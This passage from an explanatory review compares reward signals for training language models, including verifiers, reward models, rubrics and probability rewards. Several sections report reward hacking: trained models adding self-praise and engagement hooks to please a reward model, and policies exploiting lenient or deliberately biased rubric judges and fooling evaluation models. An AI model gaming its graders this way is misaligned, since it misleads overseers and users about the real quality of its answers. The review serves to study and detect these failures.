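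Bhaskar and colleagues found signs that their models had learned to tailor their responses to the reward model. In the version that reasons, training raised the share of responses containing self-praise by 22 percentage points and the share ending with a hook, such as an offer to tell the user more, by 23 points.

They also ranked responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each one. The 8-billion-parameter model that reasons did best, winning at least 60% of its comparisons with each of two other models. The version without reasoning lost 60% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although a language-model judge had scored it much higher on the benchmark the prompts came from (33.2 against 16.3, on a scale from −100 to 100). A split of about 30 to 20 could be chance, but it doesn't support the large lead the judge found. Neither study had people compare a model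 trained with a verifier to one trained with a reward model.

### Stronger models and longer training

Three hours of training on a small model is weak evidence of how far each signal can take a strong one. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer process at Nvidia, in which models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to reason over tens of thousands of tokens. After imitation, the models trained for about 800 steps using scores from a 72-billion-parameter reward model, on prompts that excluded mathematics and competitive programming. They then trained with verifiers on precise instructions, mathematics and code, in that order. The table follows the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas.

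| After this stage | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 71.6% | 56.7% | 71.7% | 66.3% |
| Reward model, general prompts | 75.1% | 67.3% | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| Verifier, instructions | 72.3% | 65.9% | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| Verifier, mathematics | 80.2% | 68.1% | 84.0% | 84.7% |
| Verifier, code | 81.8% | 71.0% | 85.4% | 83.1% |

The reward model improved programming by 10.6 points without any competitive programming prompts, more than the three verifier stages together. It had the advantage of going first, when there was more to gain. Wang and colleagues also attribute much of its effect to less wordy and repetitive reasoning, which helps a model finish within the length limit. This supports Yin and colleagues at a larger scale. In mathematics, however, the verifier added 7.9 points and the reward model 3.5. (For the 14-billion-parameter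 model, both gains were about one point.)

An early experiment by Wang and colleagues contradicts the Yin result more directly. When they left mathematics prompts in the reward-model stage, performance on AIME 2025 dropped by 2%. The difference may be due to the strength of the model being trained. Yin and colleagues' starting model solved 8% of AIME problems, so training with even an unreliable judge could move it toward better answers than it usually gave. A model that already solves more than 70% may instead learn the judge's mistakes.

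The IFEval column is a clearer exception. The reward model lowered the score by 20.8 points, and the verifier then raised it by 37.8. Bhaskar and colleagues saw a similar fall, from 56.0% to 36.4%, in their Llama reasoning model. They attribute it to the reward model, which has trouble detecting whether a response has obeyed an instruction like "do not use commas". Yin and colleagues did not test such instructions, so their finding that the type of reward barely matters on checkable tasks applies only to mathematics and code.

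The claim that reasoning needs correctness labels is therefore too strong for a small model with untapped ability. It is better supported for strong models on hard problems, where a verifier still adds more. Correctness labels may also have contributed before these experiments began, because Nvidia's models imitated programming solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with verifiers.

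### Mixing the signals and choosing an order

Most developers want models to improve on both kinds of task, so they must decide how to combine the signals. Yin and colleagues tried both an equal mix of the two kinds of prompt and training on one kind after the other.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed, reward model for both halves | 78.6% | 12.9% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
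| Mixed, verifier for mathematics | 81.0% | 14.1% | 46.5% | 76.3% |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat | 83.2% | 14.7% | 48.8% | 80.3% |
| Chat, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4% | 13.2% | 52.2% | 80.2% |

They conclude that using a verifier for the mathematics half improves mathematics a little and lowers the AlpacaEval score somewhat. The drop on AlpacaEval looks real, but the gain in mathematics may be chance, because they trained the first row's configuration twice and the other run scored 80.6% on MATH-500 and 14.4% on AIME, about the same as the second row. The sequential runs did well partly because they had twice as much training. The order of training affected scores on AlpacaEval but made almost no difference on Arena-Hard.

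*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) also supports training on a mixture of mathematics and open-ended prompts. It scored open-ended responses against reference responses instead of with a reward model. Training on open-ended prompts alone gave an average of 49.8 on mathematics, and adding mathematics prompts raised this to 51.9. The mixture averaged 30.7 on open-ended tasks, compared with 22.6 for training on mathematics alone.

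Other teams found that order matters, but they disagree about which order is best. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Thinker*, measured how training on each of four tasks changed performance on the others, then used the results to order them as code, mathematics, factual questions and creative writing. This order beat training on all four together by 6.2%. They observed that training on creative writing makes a model's output more varied, while code and mathematics make it less so, which fits with leaving writing until last. Wang and colleagues also originally put mathematics and code before training with the reward model, but switched because training with the reward model first gave the mathematics stage a better starting point.

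Nvidia changed the order again in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on checkable instructions first and moved the reward model to a later stage, where it barely affected instruction-following. The new reward model reasons about two responses before comparing them, and this stage lasted only about 30 steps, which may be why the effect was so small. Yang and colleagues write that the best order depends on the model.

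They also added a stage to repair what the others had damaged. For each kind of task, they chose the best version of the model saved so far as a teacher. The policy writes a response, and each token earns

log(teacher's probability) − log(policy's probability)

so training reinforces tokens that the teacher would have been more likely to write. In 52 steps, this raised the score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 71.5% to 85.5%, while 160 steps with the reward model reached 80.7%. The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher, which had learned from the reward model itself. For mathematics, the teacher was the version from before any reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues explain that some training with verifiers shortens a model's reasoning and so can make it worse at mathematics, which means that one checkable task can interfere with another.

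Developers haven't settled on one way to train a model in several domains. According to *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 trained each model on several domains together, while those of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash combined separate specialist models.

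## Can open-ended tasks be given criteria that a machine can check?

Developers who train one model on both mathematics and conversation usually score the mathematics with a verifier and the conversation with a reward model. Several teams have tried to replace the reward model with something closer to a verifier by breaking an open-ended request into smaller questions that a machine can answer. For example, a language model can check whether advice about a headache tells the reader when to see a doctor, even though no program can decide whether the advice is good as a whole.

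### Scoring a response against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria against which a judge, usually a language model, scores a response. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training signal in four steps:

1. A stronger language model read each prompt together with a reference answer and wrote a rubric for that prompt, with seven or eight criteria on average.
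2. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The team gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
3. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to the prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged which criteria each response met.
4. The reward was the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. GRPO then trained the policy on these rewards.

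A rubric whose only criterion is that the final answer is correct is an ordinary verifier.

Suppose someone writes that they have had a dull headache most afternoons for two weeks, and that ibuprofen helps. A rubric for this request might have five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care, such as a sudden, severe headache | 1.0 | Met | Met |
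| Recommends seeing a doctor if the headaches continue | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Explains that taking painkillers too often can cause headaches | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests keeping a headache diary | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Avoids presenting a diagnosis as certain | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 3.9/3.9 = 1.00 | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 |

Response A spends 900 words on fifteen possible causes, from eye strain to brain tumours, and gives the warning signs near the end. Response B explains in five sentences that such headaches are common, which signs would make them urgent and when to see a doctor. It ends with a question about how many days the person has taken ibuprofen. Many people would prefer B, and a worried reader might come away from A more frightened and no clearer about what to do. But no criterion covers how easily the reader can find the advice that matters, so training would push the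 policy towards A.

### What rubrics add to training

Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical models on OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it, with positive points for things a response should do and negative points for things it shouldn't. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

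| Training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the three rubric runs, the judge read the rubric and gave a single rating out of 10, which worked better overall than adding up fixed weights. Showing the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without a reference answer, so part of the benefit of the best rubrics probably comes from the expert knowledge in the reference. Generic criteria, such as whether a response is concise, did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

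The HealthBench test favours rubrics in two ways. The benchmark grades responses with rubrics, and in the main experiments GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that learned to exploit this judge's leniency would score well in both. But rubrics also helped on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where they raised scores by up to 7% (in relative terms) over training on plain ratings.

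### Matching a reference text

With a rubric, a language model still has to judge every response. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* describes a method that uses ordinary code during training instead:

1. Before training, GPT-4o mini lists the key points that a response must cover, and picks out short keywords for each point from a reference response.
2. It also writes small Python functions that check features of the reference's style, such as its length and formatting.
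3. During training, a program finds the keywords in each new response. For each key point, it takes the longest run of keywords that appear in the same order in both texts (other keywords may come between them) and divides its length by that of the longer keyword list.
4. The reward is the average of the content score and the style score.

Suppose the reference lists the warning signs as fever, stiff neck and weakness, and a response lists them as stiff neck, fever and weakness. Only two keywords can match in order, so the response scores 2/3 on this point even though it lists the same signs. The method reduces the effect of order and wording by using three references per prompt and taking the best match for each point. But it can't distinguish a warning from a reassurance that uses the same words, so a response that calls fever, a stiff neck and weakness nothing to worry about would score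 1.

### Using the policy's own probabilities

In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed VeriFree, a method for answers that can be worded in too many ways for a program to match. The policy writes its reasoning, and a program then puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go. The reward is the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning.

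If only one wording is correct, this reward equals a verifier's on average. Suppose that after some piece of reasoning about the counting problem, the policy would answer 400 in 30% of attempts. A verifier would give a reward of 1 in those attempts and 0 in the others, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues proved that removing this randomness can reduce the noise in the training updates but cannot increase it. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering subjects from law to physics, VeriFree raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% for training with a verifier model.

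Longer answers are harder to score, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, and one unexpected token can make that product tiny. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead. In the paper's example, a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the product by five, but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. *RLPR* also subtracts the average probability that the policy gives to the reference answer without any reasoning, so the reward measures how much the reasoning helped.

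With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based verifier and 49.4% for VeriFree. According to Gupta and Joshi, the reward also separates right answers from wrong ones on general questions much better than other checks do. Its AUC is about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based verifier and 0.69 for a verifier model. But probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

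This limits how well they apply to open-ended tasks. The reference answers in these experiments are only about ten words long. For the headache request, the reward would depend on how likely the policy was to write one particular doctor's paragraph, so equally good advice worded differently might receive little reward.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* compares these approaches on open-ended requests, using Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 prompts for each. FollowBench, like IFEval, tests whether responses obey explicit constraints.

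| Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | IFEval | FollowBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 32.8% | 53.5% | 43.2% | 49.0% |
| Rubric, with GPT-4o mini as judge | 31.6% | 52.7% | 43.9% | 49.5% |
| Probability of the reference (RLPR) | 31.9% | 51.7% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| Keywords and style checks | 33.6% | 54.9% | 47.8% | 54.6% |

Keywords and style checks did best on all four tests, but they beat the reward model by only 0.8 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 points on the tests of explicit constraints. The method seems to help most with requirements that were already easy to check. A model trained only to imitate reference responses to ten times as many prompts scored 56.3% on FollowBench, higher than any model trained with these rewards.

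### Tracing faults to parts of a response

A web application can have many good designs, but its buttons either work or they don't. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, built a training environment that checks such applications in stages. An application with the wrong output format or an error in its source code earns 0, and one that would fail when it runs earns 0.1. Any other application earns

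0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P)

where P is the total penalty for requirements in the rubric that it doesn't meet. More serious failures carry larger penalties.

Suppose someone asks for an application that stores friends' birthdays, and the policy writes one that loads but has a Save button that does nothing. If this fault has a penalty of 0.5, the reward is 0.6. The environment also traces the fault to the code that handles the click and to code connected with it. If the application did worse than the others in its group, the update weights the faulty code three times as heavily as unrelated code, and the connected code 1.5 times as heavily. If it did better, the update gives slightly more weight to the code without faults, so that training reinforces the broken button less than the parts that work.

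On two tests of web applications, this training raised the scores of Ling-3.0-Flash, a 124-billion-parameter model, from about 26.9% to 41.25% (MiniAppBench) and from about 71.7 to 76.19 (ArtifactsBench). These gains come from the whole training stage, not from the tracing alone. The environment also has a language model infer much of an application's behaviour from its code, so it can misjudge an application as a judge can misjudge advice.

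### Combining a check with a reward model

Checks miss qualities that a reward model may recognise, and reward models miss errors that a check would catch. But Tao and colleagues found that simple mixtures of the two scores made training unstable. Their method, HERO, lets the reward model rank responses only against others that received the same verdict from the verifier:

Rejected responses: −α + 2αs

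Accepted responses: 1 − β + 2βs

Here s is the reward model's score, rescaled so that among responses with the same verdict from the verifier, the lowest-scoring gets 0 and the highest-scoring gets 1. The constants α and β set how much the reward model can change the reward. If both are 0.05, the short solution to the counting problem that looks at last digits might get 1.05, and the solution that lists all 999 numbers might get 0.95. A response that the verifier rejects can't get more than 0.05, however high the reward model scores it.

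If every attempt at a problem is wrong, a verifier alone provides no training signal for GRPO, but HERO still ranks the attempts by giving them slightly different rewards. Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, these small differences can produce full-sized advantages. On the hardest problems, the training signal may therefore come entirely from the reward model.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. Some sets had answers that a rule could easily check, and others had answers in more flexible formats.

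| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model | Verifier | HERO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |

HERO did best each time. On one of the hard-to-check tests, ranking only the accepted attempts raised the score from 62.2% to 65.2%, while ranking only the rejected ones raised it to 68.4%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving wrong attempts partial credit, not from ranking the right ones. Every problem had a reference answer, and the reward model was built for mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show that HERO would work for advice.

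In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) added checks to a reward model for general requests. A language model decides which checks each request needs. To check facts, it finds claims on which two responses differ, gathers evidence from a search engine or its own knowledge, and scores each response. To check explicit instructions, such as a length limit, it writes and runs a Python script. The final reward is the sum of the reward model's score and the results of the checks.

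This raised accuracy at choosing the better response from 56.5% to 72.5% across three benchmarks. On the hard chat pairs in RM-Bench, where the wrong response looks more elaborate, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 60.2%. Using a search engine lowered overall accuracy to 70.3%, perhaps because it returned irrelevant material. Peng and colleagues also used the combined reward to label preference pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs with DPO did better on several benchmarks than one trained on the original reward model's labels.

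These benchmarks suit the method because the responses in most pairs differ in their facts or in whether they follow an instruction. Both pieces of advice about the missed birthday dinner would pass such checks, so only the reward model's scores would separate them. A simple sum also offers less protection than HERO, since a large enough difference in the reward model's scores can outweigh a failed check.

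### When the judge misapplies a criterion

Response B asks how many days the person has taken ibuprofen. A lenient judge might treat this question as an explanation that painkillers can cause headaches, which would raise the reward from 0.74 to 0.92. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how such errors grow during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubrics for medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the judge's verdicts.

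| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical verdicts that wrongly accept a criterion, before training | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Medical verdicts that wrongly reject a criterion, before training | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Newly accepted medical criteria that the whole panel rejected | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Newly accepted science criteria that the whole panel rejected | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

The last two rows cover criteria that the judge had rejected 25 steps earlier and now accepted. By the end of medical training with GPT-4o mini as the judge, about two thirds of this new credit was false. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share was lower and didn't rise. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

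Mahmoud and colleagues sorted by cause 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly marked a criterion as met. In 36.0%, the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response left out or only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria with several requirements might therefore help with either judge.

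Some criteria are also harder to apply than others. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a judge can check length or format almost without error, but not tone or helpfulness. *RubricEval* (2026) tests judges on 3,486 individual verdicts about whether a response followed an instruction. On the harder subset, where guessing would give 50%, GPT-4o scored 55.97%, and Gupta and Joshi report scores from 55.65% to 84.81% across 18 judges.

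Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to test whether policies would exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditing agent without access to the judge flagged all six runs.

A stronger judge may only make this exploitation harder to detect. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies exploited judges that didn't reason, whatever the judges' size. Policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger model used for evaluation, and won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on a version of Arena-Hard.

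### When the rubric lists the wrong criteria

The fault was in the rubric, not in the judge's decision to give Response A full marks. To look for this kind of failure, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare medical responses from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher than the original model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

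An imbalance in the rubrics could explain this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those for avoiding something or being correct carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also became longer and made more false claims. Listing the facts an answer needs is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. HealthBench's physician-written criteria are less lopsided (76.1% against 22.5%), but the panel's preferences reversed there too.

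The study doesn't prove that this imbalance caused the decline, and each configuration had only one training run. No people compared the responses, and judges without a rubric have their own biases. But a general bias towards longer answers can't explain why the panel preferred the original model, because the trained model's answers were longer.

Adding criteria about what to avoid may not be enough unless they are weighted heavily. Suppose the headache rubric had a sixth criterion, that the response leaves out unlikely causes, which only B meets. B would still lose unless this criterion weighed more than 1.0, the combined weight of the two that only A meets. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) applies the same reasoning when it instructs the judge to weight each "avoid" criterion so that a response loses at least as much by breaking it as it could gain by adding more content. Someone still has to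 think of the right criteria, and models may be poor at this. Removing the pitfalls from Gunjal and colleagues' model-written rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%.

Another remedy, from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for a policy to tailor its responses to a fixed list, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts.

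### Do rubrics make preferences checkable?

One argument for rubrics is that they preserve information a preference label discards. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that verdicts on individual criteria are enough to tell which response scores higher, but a preference doesn't reveal which criteria a response met. Rubric scores also show how far apart two responses are, which a ranking can't. Rubrics seem to help judges too. Gunjal and colleagues tested judges of several sizes on pairs of responses, one approved by a practitioner and the other a deliberately altered version of it. With a rubric, every judge picked the approved response more often, and the smallest judges improved most.

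The opposing view is that graders still disagree, but now about which criteria to choose, how to weight them and how to apply them. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business-school cases each wrote their own rubrics for the same questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two differed in length by 3.6 criteria on average. On one case, the graders' scores for the same work ranged from 0% to 100%.

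Choosing weights for the criteria also requires judgement. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) shows that with equal weights, a response can make up for a factual error by meeting several minor criteria about style. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the importance labels did no harm (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them). But in their best-performing method, a language model judge decided how to combine the criteria, so the criteria were still weighted in a way nobody could inspect.

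People and models also disagree about whether a response meets a given criterion. In *Autorubric* (2026), two language models agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. Much of the disagreement was about how strict to be, since in three quarters of the cases Gemini-3-Flash judged that the response met the criterion and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that it didn't. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that one lenient grader scored a model 27.4 points higher on HealthBench's hard subset than OpenAI had. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people marking students' economics answers often agreed more on the total score than on single criteria, partly because opposite disagreements cancel out in a total.

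The evidence supports the sceptics on preferences, but rubrics are still useful where experts broadly agree on what a response needs. Doctors can list the warning signs for a headache, and a judge can check thousands of responses for them. In the missed dinner example, a criterion such as "recommends contacting the friend today" would favour the phone call over the letter, even though 40 people in a hundred prefer the letter. Without that criterion, both responses might get full marks, and the model would not learn which is better. A rubric lets other people see and challenge the developer's choice, but that choice may still be wrong.

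A rubric for one person avoids this conflict, and the Personalized RewardBench results suggest that a judge can apply one well. For example, if the person who missed the dinner says that the friend hates talking on the phone, the rubric would favor the letter over the call.
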